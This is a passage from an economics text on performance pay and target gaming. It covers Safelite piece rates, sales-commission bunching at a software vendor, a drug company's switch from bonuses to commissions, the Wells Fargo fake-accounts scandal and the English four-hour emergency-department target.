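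The improvement at Safelite also lasted, growing from 29 per cent just after the switch to 55 per cent a year later. Some of that growth may reflect the departure of slow fitters, because this estimate is not limited to comparing each fitter with himself. But the gain would have shrunk if it had come from what psychologists call the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder for a while because something has changed.

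Both Safelite and its fitters gained. The same fitter produced 20 per cent more and earned 9.6 per cent more on average, so he kept about half the value of his extra work. Across the whole workforce, output rose by 36 per cent and pay per day by 6.6 per cent. The labour cost of each unit fell from $44 to $35 in the raw averages, partly because Safelite switched its low-wage areas first.

The obvious danger of a piece rate is careless work. In the two-task model, care is the unmeasured task, so a bonus on the number of windscreens should make fitters neglect it. Safelite dealt with this by holding fitters responsible for faulty work. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the firm's records identified the fitter. He had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take another paid job.

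Lazear describes a second arrangement, which relied on pressure from colleagues. When a customer reported a defect, the firm assigned the repair to a randomly chosen fitter in the same shop, who did it unpaid. Fitters knew whose mistakes they were correcting, and they pressed colleagues to improve or resign if they caused too many repairs. Lazear gives no defect rates in the 1996 paper, but in the 2000 version he found that quality under piece rates was comparable to quality under hourly pay.

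Lazear writes that the data "unambiguously refuted" the claim that paying for output may reduce it. Evidence from one firm can show only that such a reduction is not inevitable, and he concedes in the same paper that Safelite is a single case in which piece rates looked especially promising. Safelite's output was easy to count, and the firm could trace most faults to a person. Lazear expects piece rates to suit managerial and professional jobs less well, and he stresses that the results do not mean every firm should adopt them.

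### A commission rate that rises with sales

Enterprise software means large, expensive systems for companies, which can take years to sell. Vendors usually pay salespeople a percentage of each sale, as Safelite paid its fitters for each unit, but the percentage itself rises as they sell more. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied such a scheme at a leading vendor. The commission ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, depending on how much the salesperson had sold that quarter. Froeb (2013), in *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates*, summarises the study and gives these steps as typical:

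| Sales in the quarter | Commission rate |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2% |
| $500,000 | 5% |
| $1,000,000 | 8% |
| $8,000,000 | 25% |

Suppose a saleswoman has two customers who will each pay $600,000, one this quarter and one next quarter, and her commission rate applies to everything she sells in a quarter. If she closes one deal in each quarter, she earns 5 per cent of $600,000 twice, or $60,000. If she closes both this quarter, she earns 8 per cent of $1.2 million, or $96,000.

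The second customer may want a reason to sign early, so she could offer $200,000 off the price. That would bring her total down to exactly $1 million and her commission to $80,000. She would still earn $20,000 more than if she had waited. The vendor would pay that extra $20,000 and lose $200,000 in revenue. If each higher rate applied only to sales above its threshold, she would still gain from combining the deals, but less.

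The same schedule can also make her delay a sale. If this quarter is going badly and she expects a large deal in the next, a small contract earns her more if it counts towards next quarter's larger total. She may offer the customer a discount to wait.

In *The Cost of Comp Plans*, Kwak describes how Larkin looked for this behaviour. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal size was about $350,000, and the average discount was more than 30 per cent. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. The difference varied with what else the salesperson sold in each quarter. Larkin could then estimate how much extra discount salespeople gave to close a deal in the quarter when it earned them more.

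The salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue, which Froeb notes is about as much as it paid in commissions. About 75 per cent of sales occurred on the last day of a quarter and 5 per cent on the first, whereas an even spread over working days would have put less than 2 per cent on each. The sales and customers were real, unlike the accounts that employees invented at Wells Fargo.

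Larkin tested whether the vendor might have wanted some of these discounts, and found that this explanation did not account for the results. A company can sometimes earn more by charging customers different prices according to what they are willing to pay. The vendor could have charged the full price to customers who needed the software at once, and saved its discounts for those who were prepared to wait until the end of the quarter.

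A reader of Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the industry blamed executives. In his experience, managers under pressure to meet quarterly targets push the whole sales force to close deals, and a salesperson can rarely grant a 30 per cent discount without approval. This pressure could well explain why so many contracts close on the last day of the quarter. It does less to explain why prices fell when the individual salesperson stood to gain, since it would also affect colleagues with nothing to gain.

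Requiring managers to approve discounts is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because managers often have quotas of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, examined sales managers at 244 firms. Managers who are just short of a quota have a reason to keep poor performers and lower those employees' quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of decisions to do either. A manager in that position has little reason to refuse a discount that would bring in one more contract before the quarter ends.

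### Replacing bonuses with commissions

Larkin's study covers one pay scheme at one vendor, so it cannot show how the same salespeople would have behaved under a different one. Kishore, Rao and colleagues persuaded a drug company in an emerging economy to change its scheme. Their paper, *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (2013), compares results in 458 sales territories over the 18 months before the change and the 18 months after it.

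Under the old plan, salespeople received a salary and a lump-sum bonus if their territory reached its quarterly quota. The new plan paid a commission of 8.33 per cent on all sales above a lower quota, set at 70 per cent of the old one. Kishore and colleagues designed the two plans to pay the same amount to a territory that exactly reached the old quota. They differ everywhere else, as this calculation for an old quota of 100 shows:

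| Sales in the quarter | Bonus under the old plan | Commission under the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Under the old plan, a salesperson whose territory was heading for 80 had no financial reason to sell more unless it could reach 100, or after it had reached 100. The new plan rewarded additional sales in both cases. Only 14 per cent of salespeople had met their quarterly quota under bonuses, while 60 per cent met the lower quota under commissions.

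Kishore and colleagues estimate that the change raised sales per person by about 24 per cent. The weakest territories improved most, by about 40 per cent at the tenth percentile compared with 20 per cent at the ninetieth. This fits the explanation that many weaker groups had stopped trying for a bonus they didn't expect to get.

However, the size of the gain is uncertain. The firm moved every territory to the new plan in October 2008, so no comparison group stayed on bonuses. The market was also growing quickly, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of the plan from other changes at that time. Unadjusted average quarterly sales per person rose by 10 per cent. Leaving the sales quota out of the main calculation more than doubles the estimated effect.

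The evidence on timing is better, because it compares territories in different positions under the same plan. If salespeople relax once they have met their quota, sales should fall in the last month of the quarter and then return to normal. If they are instead holding orders back, an unusually good month should follow the fall.

When bonuses were in place, territories that had met their quota with a month to spare sold about a third less than usual in that month, then about a third more than usual in the next. Sales also fell by about a quarter in territories that had reached less than a third of their quota, with a smaller rise afterwards. Salespeople there had little hope of a bonus that quarter, so a sale was worth more to them in the next one. In some territories between these extremes, salespeople seem to have brought orders forward to reach the quota. Both extremes were rare, so the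 estimates for them rest on a small part of the data.

Most of this disappeared under commissions. In territories that had passed the new quota, sales were higher in the last month and did not fall correspondingly in the following month. The extra sales therefore seem to have come from salespeople working more or doing different work.

### What the commission left out

The salespeople's two main jobs were visiting pharmacies to persuade the owners to stock the firm's drugs, and visiting doctors to explain the drugs and encourage prescriptions. Pharmacy visits led directly to sales. A successful visit to a doctor might not produce a sale that quarter, because a pharmacist could legally substitute an equivalent brand. The firm considered doctor visits important for its long-term business but had no good measure of their results. It set a minimum, equal to roughly 7.5 doctor visits a day, and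 penalised groups that fell below it.

After the firm introduced commissions, doctor visits fell from 10.1 to 7.9 a day, while pharmacy visits rose from 4.9 to 6.7. The difference was largest once salespeople had met their quota:

| Doctor visits per day by salespeople who met their quota | Bonus plan | Commission plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before reaching it | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| After reaching it | 13.0 | 6.9 |

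Salespeople working towards a bonus neglected doctors about as much as those on commission did. Once they had earned the bonus, they could gain nothing more from selling, so they caught up on the work that paid nothing. Salespeople on commission could always earn more by selling, and after meeting their quota they fell slightly below the firm's minimum.

Kishore and colleagues present this as an advantage of bonuses, because a limit on what people can earn leaves them free for other tasks. But the table covers only the minority who met the quota under the old plan. The others also made about ten doctor visits a day, and many of them probably had no realistic chance of a bonus. People kept doing the unpaid work under the old plan partly because it gave most of them so little reason to do the paid work. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage when an important task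 is hard to measure.

The new plan got rid of most of the timing games but created another distortion, because each salesperson made about two fewer doctor visits per day. Whether the firm gained overall depends on what those visits were worth over several years, and the study followed the new plan for only 18 months. If doctors gradually forgot the firm's brands, some of the gain in sales came at the expense of later sales. The visit figures also come from the salespeople's own reports, which managers checked at random.

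Other firms have had similar difficulties when they changed their quotas. Chung and Narayandas (2017), in *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, tested daily quotas in place of monthly ones. Salespeople no longer gave up on the month after a bad week, but they turned to cheaper products, which hurt profits. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tried to make bonuses more motivating at 294 car dealerships by paying them in advance and taking them back from those that missed their targets. The somewhat imprecise results suggest that the change did substantial harm and that a stronger motive for gaming can explain it.

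Thresholds can still raise output. Kuhn and Yu, in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail teams whose pay included a bonus and a commission rate that rose at several points. Teams sold more on average on days when one of these thresholds was within reach. But they often stopped close to the point where the rate rose, even though further sales would have paid more. They seem to have treated the threshold as a goal and relaxed once they reached it. Removing every threshold may therefore reduce effort, though it also removes a reason to move sales around.

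Putting less emphasis on quotas has worked in at least one company. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a firm that changed its pay plan in this way after researchers analysed its data and suggested it. Revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $12 million a year. That is encouraging, but the drug company's experience is a reason to ask what happened to the work that did not bring in revenue.

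### Why piece rates suited Safelite better

A Safelite fitter had few ways to raise his count without doing useful work. He did not negotiate the price of a windscreen, and a driver with broken glass usually wants it replaced soon. The software salesperson negotiated both the price and the date with a customer who could often wait another three months. Like Kerr's clerks, she knew things her managers did not, and could use them to judge how large a discount would get the customer to sign sooner.

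The steadily rising commission rate made such decisions worth her while. Under linear pay, with a single rate on every sale, she would have earned the same from two deals whether she closed both in one quarter or one in each of two quarters.

Yet Safelite's plan was not perfectly linear either, because a fitter whose earnings were below the guaranteed wage got nothing extra for another windscreen. A fitter who was certain to finish the week on the guarantee could have gained by leaving a job until the following week. Lazear does not examine whether anyone did this, but fitters probably had much less room to do it than software salespeople, because a delayed job left a customer without a windscreen. Thresholds do the most damage when people can easily shift results from one pay period to another.

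The two firms also differed in how much employees paid for the losses they caused. Safelite charged the fitter for the glass he broke. In the example above, the saleswoman gave away $200,000 of the vendor's money and lost only $16,000 of her own commission, which the higher rate more than made up for. A reader of Froeb's article describes car dealerships where a salesperson who goes below a set price has the difference taken out of the commission. Software vendors could do something similar, or pay commission on profit instead of revenue, though the same reader warns that too much emphasis on profit could lose some worthwhile sales.

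Froeb proposes a simpler change, in which the vendor would pay a flat commission rate, removing the reason to bunch deals, and share the savings with its salespeople through a higher commission. Going by Larkin's figures, those savings would be substantial. A flat rate would not solve the drug company's problem, because it would still pay nothing for tasks that do not lead to a sale.

### Why vendors may keep a costly scheme

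The 6 to 8 per cent is an estimate of one cost of the scheme, and it leaves out any benefits. High commission rates may make people work harder, and the extra sales could be worth more than the discounts.

According to Froeb, the only reason managers give for using these schemes is that they need them to keep their best salespeople. These salespeople can sell several times as much as their colleagues, and a scheme that reaches 25 per cent pays them accordingly.

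*Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees* (Larkin and Leider, 2011) suggests that these schemes also attract people who overestimate themselves. In a laboratory experiment, people solved multiplication problems and chose between a flat rate per correct answer and a rate that rose with their score. The experimenters set each person's rising rate so that they would earn slightly more from the flat rate if they performed as well as they had in the practice rounds.

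Highly overconfident people were 45 percentage points more likely to choose the rising rate when it was the wrong choice, and the mistake cost them 15 per cent of their earnings in those rounds. They did not learn from it, even when the experimenters told them how much they had lost. People who chose the flat rate performed 8 per cent worse than people who were randomly assigned it, which suggests that it attracted some less motivated people.

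An employer could benefit from overconfident salespeople because they may accept a job for commissions they will never earn, and because they may be better at a job in which most customers say no. Larkin and Leider cite a survey at one enterprise software company in which the average salesperson expected to earn nearly eight times the actual average commission. Nobody paid the respondents to answer accurately, so some may have been boasting. The experiment also doesn't show that rising rates save money overall, since people on the rising rate earned more on average than people on the flat one.

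Kwak, who worked in enterprise software, thinks the main obstacle is distrust. Experienced salespeople would assume that any new plan was an attempt to cut their pay, and some would leave. They can change employers easily, so if only one vendor moved to a flat rate, it could lose its best people to competitors that still offered 25 per cent.

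## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, met their quotas partly by opening accounts that customers had not asked for and often did not know about. They opened millions of these accounts between 2002 and 2016, a practice people at the bank called "gaming". The software salespeople, by contrast, cut prices and moved dates on purchases that their customers did make.

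Wells Fargo admitted the main facts in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, part of a 2020 settlement. The bank's independent directors had already published their own account, the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which their lawyers conducted 100 interviews. The harshest account is the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. It contains the OCC's allegations against five former executives, not findings.

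### What the bank wanted and what it counted

The bank's stated intent was reasonable. A customer who holds several products from one bank brings in more revenue, is less likely to leave, and may be better served. Wells Fargo told investors that it sold people only what they needed and would use.

Wells Fargo published a "cross-sell ratio", the number of products per household, and set a target of at least eight with the slogan "Eight is Great". Branch managers counted products sold per day. An account that nobody used raised both the ratio and the daily count. The bank usually closed an empty checking or savings account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay in the ratio for up to four years, and debit cards were the largest category in it.

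The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set each year's sales goals as a percentage increase over the previous year's sales. In 2002 a manager proposed growth of 4 per cent, and Carrie Tolstedt, then head of regional banking, asked for 10 to 15 per cent. She ran the whole division from 2007. The division's leaders raised the goals nearly every year until 2013, although colleagues called the goals "50/50 plans" because only half the regions could be expected to meet them.

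Wells Fargo based each year's sales goals on the previous year's sales. Those included sales made by gaming the goals, so gaming in one year raised the goals for the next. Suppose a branch sells 100 products, of which customers want 80. If the goal rises by 10 per cent a year and demand stays the same, the branch needs 30 unwanted sales the next year and 41 the year after. Regional managers made this argument to the division's leaders, who mostly took it for haggling over targets.

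### Bonuses, rankings and the fear of dismissal

Bonuses were tiered. In early 2012, a banker could receive $250 for a quarter by averaging about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 by averaging 11, and $800 by averaging 13. These tiers resemble the commission thresholds in software sales, but the sums were small, and fear seems to have mattered more than money. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct. Many of these employees blamed pressure to meet goals, and few mentioned bonuses. People caught cheating have a motive to blame pressure, but other evidence in the investigation supported their accounts.

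Employees faced daily pressure to meet their sales quotas. Scorecards showed how each employee stood against the plan, and "Motivator" reports ranked the districts. Every January the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called "Jump into January", and bankers held back accounts from December to count them in the new year. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales. According to the OCC, the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016.

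### How employees produced sales

Employees made many of the extra sales without forgery, by talking customers into a second checking account or signing up relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Other employees used customers' personal details to open accounts without permission, and forged signatures when needed.

The bank did try to exclude worthless sales by attaching conditions to the credit an employee received. Each condition was another measure, and employees found ways to meet it:

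| What the bank required or checked | What some employees did |
|---|---|
| A first deposit in a new account, at one time $100 | Moved the customer's money in from another account, or used their own |
| At least one payment through a new bill-payment service | Persuaded the customer to make a token payment |
| A debit card with an active PIN before opening an online banking profile | Ordered a card without consent and set the PIN themselves |
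| Good scores in customer surveys | Changed the customer's phone number or email address so that the bank could not ask |

The bank called the first of these tricks "simulated funding". It was worse for customers than an empty account, because employees moved their money without permission. A stricter definition of a sale had led some employees to go from opening useless accounts to misusing customers' money.

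Managers could also treat a quality standard as permission for a certain amount of bad work. The bank tracked the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. The head of its Arizona region told a district manager to stay above the required 87.5 per cent, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Tolstedt presented Arizona as a model for other regions.

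### Counting the suspect accounts

Consultants could not ask every customer about every account, so they looked for suspicious patterns of use. In a typical case of simulated funding, an account received exactly the minimum deposit from another account and then had no further activity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016) reported 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that employees might have opened and funded without permission. Adding suspect credit cards and other accounts brought the total to about 2.1 million.

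Wells Fargo (2017) reported that a wider review of 165 million accounts opened from January 2009 to September 2016 had raised the total to 3.5 million. About 981,000 of these came from the added years. Most of the remaining increase came from changes in method, which raised the count for the original period to 2.55 million.

The true number of unauthorised accounts could be higher or lower than 3.5 million. That figure probably includes accounts that customers had authorised, because some customers open an account and never use it. But the review left out the years from 2002 to 2008 and did not cover debit cards, which employees often issued without consent.

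The accounts earned the bank very little directly. Only about 190,000 of the 3.5 million incurred fees, and refunds on them came to $6.1 million, an average of $32 each. The accounts also had little effect on the published ratio, which stood at about 6. Consultants to the directors calculated that removing all the suspect and unfunded accounts from the original period would have lowered it by at most 0.04.

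Idle products inflated the ratio far more. The division's leaders privately recognised that as many as a tenth of the products it counted had gone unused in the past year. In 2013 the ratio rose by 0.11 to what the bank called a record. Of that rise, 0.04 came from adding a previously uncounted type of account, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year. The division then developed a ratio that counted only active products, but never published it, partly because Tolstedt and others feared that investors would ask about past sales.

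### Why the rules against gaming did not stop it

Wells Fargo had always forbidden employees to game their sales quotas. In 2002 it set up a task force that produced ethics training and a certification programme, and it resolved to hold employees "strictly accountable". Few employees who forged signatures could have thought the bank's code allowed it.

But the bank, which checked sales every day, seldom checked whether customers had consented to new accounts. Its head of investigations told the OCC that an employee who missed her sales goals could be almost certain her boss would know, but was very unlikely to be caught if she opened an unauthorised account. Until about 2012, the bank learned of misconduct only when a customer or colleague complained. It then began to search its data for a few kinds of gaming, but investigated only the most extreme cases. According to the OCC, from July 2014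 about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding, and the bank referred an average of three a month for investigation. These signs didn't prove misconduct, but a referral rate of one in 10,000 was too low to deter many employees.

The same managers also passed on both the written rule and the daily instructions. One district manager told a new employee to do whatever it took to meet the numbers "unless it was downright unethical". An employee who did whatever it took pleased her boss by the evening, but one who held back on ethical grounds might miss her goal, and nobody measured what she had refused to do.

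### Why dismissals left the cause in place

Between 2011 and 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed more than 5,300 employees, nearly all of them in branches, for sales misconduct that affected customers. Each dismissal left a vacancy with the same quota. Staff turnover in the division was at least 30 per cent a year, so many of those who filled the vacancies were inexperienced. Meanwhile, the bank promoted people who sold a lot, and some of them took their methods to new branches.

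Senior managers mistook the dismissals for evidence that the division was working properly. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned in late 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of the division's employees each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. But the 1 per cent included only employees who had been caught, and the bank dismissed different employees each year.

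Managers also had reasons not to look harder for sales gaming. Sales made up about a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and 20 to 25 per cent for more senior ones. Tolstedt's own pay depended partly on growth in cross-selling. A manager who uncovered gaming would lose sales from this year's figures, have to replace staff, and still face a goal based on the old total. The OCC alleges that executives kept the detection thresholds high because lower ones would have meant more dismissals and shown that the problem went beyond a few "bad apples".

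In December 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the quotas, the bank stopped its data searches for about seven months. The directors wrote that it did so to look for the root cause, because some executives thought it was firing people blindly. According to the OCC, the bank wanted fewer dismissals. It may have had both motives, but the sales goals were still in place after the pause.

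### Unforeseen, or known and tolerated?

Senior managers in the division knew of gaming by 2002, when the bank dismissed a group of employees at a branch in Colorado. In August 2004 an internal investigator reported that annual cases of gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. He wrote that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs. Two other banks had greatly reduced dismissals for gaming by changing their incentives. He recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing the goals and stop threatening people who missed them. The report reached the chief auditor and several other managers, but a later memorandum to Tolstedt omitted its content.

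She already knew of the risk. In an email to Stumpf that same year, she had warned that a bank that rewarded only sales per day was "asking for trouble". By 2012, regional leaders were regularly telling her that the goals led to worthless accounts and misconduct.

Management did not tell the board the full extent of the problem. It first listed sales practices among the bank's noteworthy risks in February 2014. In May 2015 a board committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed, and management gave a figure of about 230, from one investigation. Internal figures showed 1,229 dismissals and resignations over sales practices in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The directors learned the total from the settlements of September 2016.

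On the more lenient reading, roughly the directors' own, the division's leaders believed in a sales model that had worked for years. They accepted some unwanted accounts as a shop accepts returned goods, and failed to see that many were unauthorised. They blamed individuals because they mistook a symptom for the cause. The directors thought Tolstedt probably withheld information so that she could deal with the problem in her own way, but this is a guess about her motives, since she declined to be interviewed. The directors also had their own reputations to consider. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they had largely ignored the board's central part in the scandal.

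The OCC argues that executives knew the sales goals were causing misconduct and tolerated it because the sales model was profitable. High pressure produced more genuine sales as well as false ones, and the division earned more than half of the company's profits. In the OCC's view, the executives deliberately set unreasonable goals and designed the controls to miss most of the misconduct.

The evidence shows that the effects were foreseen, at least after 2004. In October 2012 Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for the goals, described setting them as a "balancing act" and quoted the investor Charlie Munger's remark that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating". Wells Fargo has since admitted that, until about 2015, the division's leaders regarded poor sales quality and integrity as a cost of doing business. This puts the later years closer to what Kerr called hypocrisy than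 to a design error. It is less certain that anyone deliberately built weak controls or understood how many customers the misconduct affected. The division's leaders may not have wanted the fraud, but they were unwilling to risk losing sales to prevent it.

### What changed

Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016. A new pay plan raised the share of fixed pay and based bonuses on customer service and keeping customers. The bank also began sending mystery shoppers to branches and automatically emailing customers after an account was opened to confirm that they had agreed to it. The emails address the old weakness most directly, because the bank no longer waits for a complaint before checking consent. They work only if the address is right, and employees had falsified contact details before. The new bonuses give employees a reason to do so again, because they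 depend partly on customers' opinions of the service.

In September 2016 the bank was fined $100 million by the CFPB, $35 million by the OCC and $50 million by Los Angeles. The board later took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. The Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes the 2020 settlement, in which the government agreed not to prosecute the bank if it met certain conditions for three years.

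In February 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk management. The Fed did not lift this asset cap until June 2025. Unlike a fine, the cap cost the bank more the longer the improvements took, which gave senior managers a reason to find problems they had previously been better off ignoring.

Measures of sales conduct improved before the bank ended its sales goals. The share of new accounts that received a real deposit fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then rose above 95 per cent by 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct fell from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. The bank modestly lowered its goals and monitored its staff more closely in those years, so the timing is consistent with the view that the goals had caused much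 of the trouble.

Both figures are imperfect evidence. By the end of 2013 the deposit rate counted towards bankers' bonuses, and simulated funding raises that rate. But suspected simulated funding was falling over the same period, so it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The number of allegations depends on how willing people are to report. Both series end in 2016, so they don't cover the period after the quotas ended. The end of the asset cap shows that the Federal Reserve was satisfied with the bank's management and controls, which is indirect evidence about what employees do in the branches.

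## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

From 2004 the government required English hospitals to deal with nearly every emergency patient within four hours. Hospital managers, like managers at Wells Fargo, could lose their jobs for missing a numerical target. Some of the ways staff met the deadline did nothing for patients, and ambulance services with a similar target altered their records. But the four-hour target also shortened waits and saved lives, according to the most detailed study of it.

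### The deadline and the penalties

The government announced the target in its NHS Plan of 2000, according to the King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*. Within four hours of a patient's arrival at the accident and emergency (A&E) department, staff must admit them to a ward, transfer them to another hospital or send them home. In December 2004 hospitals had to meet this limit for 98 per cent of patients, and in November 2010 the government lowered the figure to 95 per cent.

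*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the incentives. Hospitals that reached the required level early received money for investment, and managers who repeatedly missed it were likely to be fired. By 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95 per cent in any week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, which was more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. A hospital with 1,000 patients a week would pay nothing if 50 stayed over four hours, and $15,300 if 51 did. The fine created the same kind of threshold as a sales quota. However, interviews with managers suggest that hospitals tried to keep as many patients as possible under four hours every day, whatever the required percentage.

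The target was a stand-in for prompt and safe emergency care. Before it, patients could spend 12 hours on a trolley. Emergency consultants Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson said in a debate reported by Medical Xpress (2017) that being a sick patient in an emergency department had been "pretty awful". They argued that the target reduced crowding, which studies consistently associate with more deaths and longer hospital stays. But the measure records only whether a patient left within four hours, so it doesn't distinguish a correct diagnosis from a wrong one, or a stay of four hours and five minutes from a stay of 12 hours.

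### "Targets and terror"

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, asked how reliable such figures were. They called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning, in which factory managers met their production targets at the expense of quality. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals or an ambulance service. A trust that missed its main targets faced public shaming, and its managers could lose their jobs.

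Departures from A&E bunched just before the deadline. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cited official data published in 2009 in which 66 per cent of the patients leaving in the last ten minutes before four hours went to a ward, compared with 21 per cent of all A&E patients. Bunching shows that staff responded to the deadline, but it does not show how. They might have treated patients sooner, changed what counted as waiting, or written down a false time. The practices that Bevan and Hood collected differ in the same way:

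| What hospitals did | What happened to patients |
|---|---|
| Brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured performance | Emergency patients got faster care, but perhaps only for that period |
| Cancelled planned operations during the same period | Emergency patients got faster care at other patients' expense |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours | They waited as long or longer, but the clock started later |
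| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for admission | They stayed on trolleys, but counted as admitted |

Holding patients in ambulances could also harm people who were nowhere near the hospital, because the crews could not answer other calls.

Ambulance services had their own target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 per cent. After the government made it a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses in the corrected records jumped at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, whereas in accurate records it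 falls unevenly from one minute to the next.

This spike is stronger evidence of false records than the one in A&E. A doctor can decide at three hours and fifty minutes to admit a patient, but an ambulance crew has little control over whether it arrives just before or just after eight minutes. Trusts could also improve their figures without changing any times, because the definition of a life-threatening call was loose. Some trusts put under 10 per cent of emergency calls in this category, and others put in over 50 per cent. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which made real responses faster for people in towns and slower for everyone else.

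The worst documented harm came from a target for planned care. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

They could not estimate how much of the overall improvement was false, because nobody systematically audited the data. They called this gap an "audit hole" and suspected that central government preferred not to look. They proposed independent checks of the data, in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about when and how officials would measure performance, so that hospitals could not bring in extra staff just for the week that counted.

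### How much of the improvement was false?

In 2004–05, hospitals recorded 96 per cent of patients as leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. Some of the gap may come from false records, and some from patients who misjudged the time or included time in an ambulance, which the hospital did not count.

Gruber and colleagues looked for false times in records from 2011 to 2013. If staff record times honestly, each final digit from 0 to 9 should be about equally common. If they often write 3:59 for patients who left later, there will be too many nines. By this test, staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. The test could miss false times with more varied final digits, but the hospitals' results also suggest that false recording was limited. In 2011–12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage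 points, and they would have had good reason to record more false times if they could do so freely.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested all 155 hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 for effort substitution, in which staff neglect unmeasured work, and for gaming, which they defined as making performance look better when it is not. They found dramatic reductions in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

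This is evidence against large-scale cheating by hospitals, but it does not refute the individual cases that Bevan and Hood describe. A practice can be serious at a minority of trusts without showing in the national results. Kelman and Friedman's definition of gaming is also narrower than the one used here. A hospital that moves a patient to a ward after three hours and 55 minutes just to meet the target has ended that patient's stay in A&E, so its figures are accurate. The move improves the hospital's measured performance but may not serve the target's purpose.

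### Using the spike to estimate the effect

Gruber and colleagues studied how the target affected patients. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments, but no comparable data from before 2004 and no English hospitals without the target. They therefore used the bunching to estimate what would have happened without the deadline.

The researchers counted departures in ten-minute intervals and assumed that the four-hour deadline affected only patients who left between three hours and six hours forty minutes after arriving. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside that range and used it to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval within the range without the deadline. More patients left in the hour before the deadline than the curve predicted, and fewer left after it. The researchers set the upper end of the range so that the surplus equalled the shortfall,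 because the deadline changes when patients leave, not how many arrive.

By this method, the deadline shortened the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes among those who left within the affected range. Patients who left within four hours only because of the deadline did so 59 minutes sooner on average.

Estimating the effect on deaths also requires adjusting for how sick the patients are, because those who stay longer tend to be sicker. When staff move such patients out before four hours, the death rate among people leaving in the hour before the deadline rises, even if nobody's health has changed. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people leaving in that hour would have left then without the deadline, and that 2.5 per cent of them would have died within 30 days. The other 40 per cent would have stayed past four hours, and 3.5 per cent of them would have died within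 30 days. The expected death rate for the whole group is then 2.9 per cent. If only 2.5 per cent actually die, the deadline has lowered the rate by 0.4 percentage points. The split in this example is invented, but Gruber and colleagues did calculate an expected rate of 2.9 per cent and find a reduction of 0.4 percentage points.

The study's main results for patients who left in the hour before the deadline are below. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from its standard errors.

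| Outcome | Expected without the deadline | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | 37.9% of patients | +12% | +8% to +17% |
| Tests in A&E | 2.4 per patient | +5% | 0% to +9% |
| Treatments in A&E | 2.1 per patient | −2% | −4% to +1% |
| Cost over 30 days | $2,607 per patient | +5% | +2% to +8% |
| Death within 30 days | 2.9% of patients | −14% | −18% to −10% |
| Death within 90 days | 4.8% of patients | −8% | −12% to −4% |
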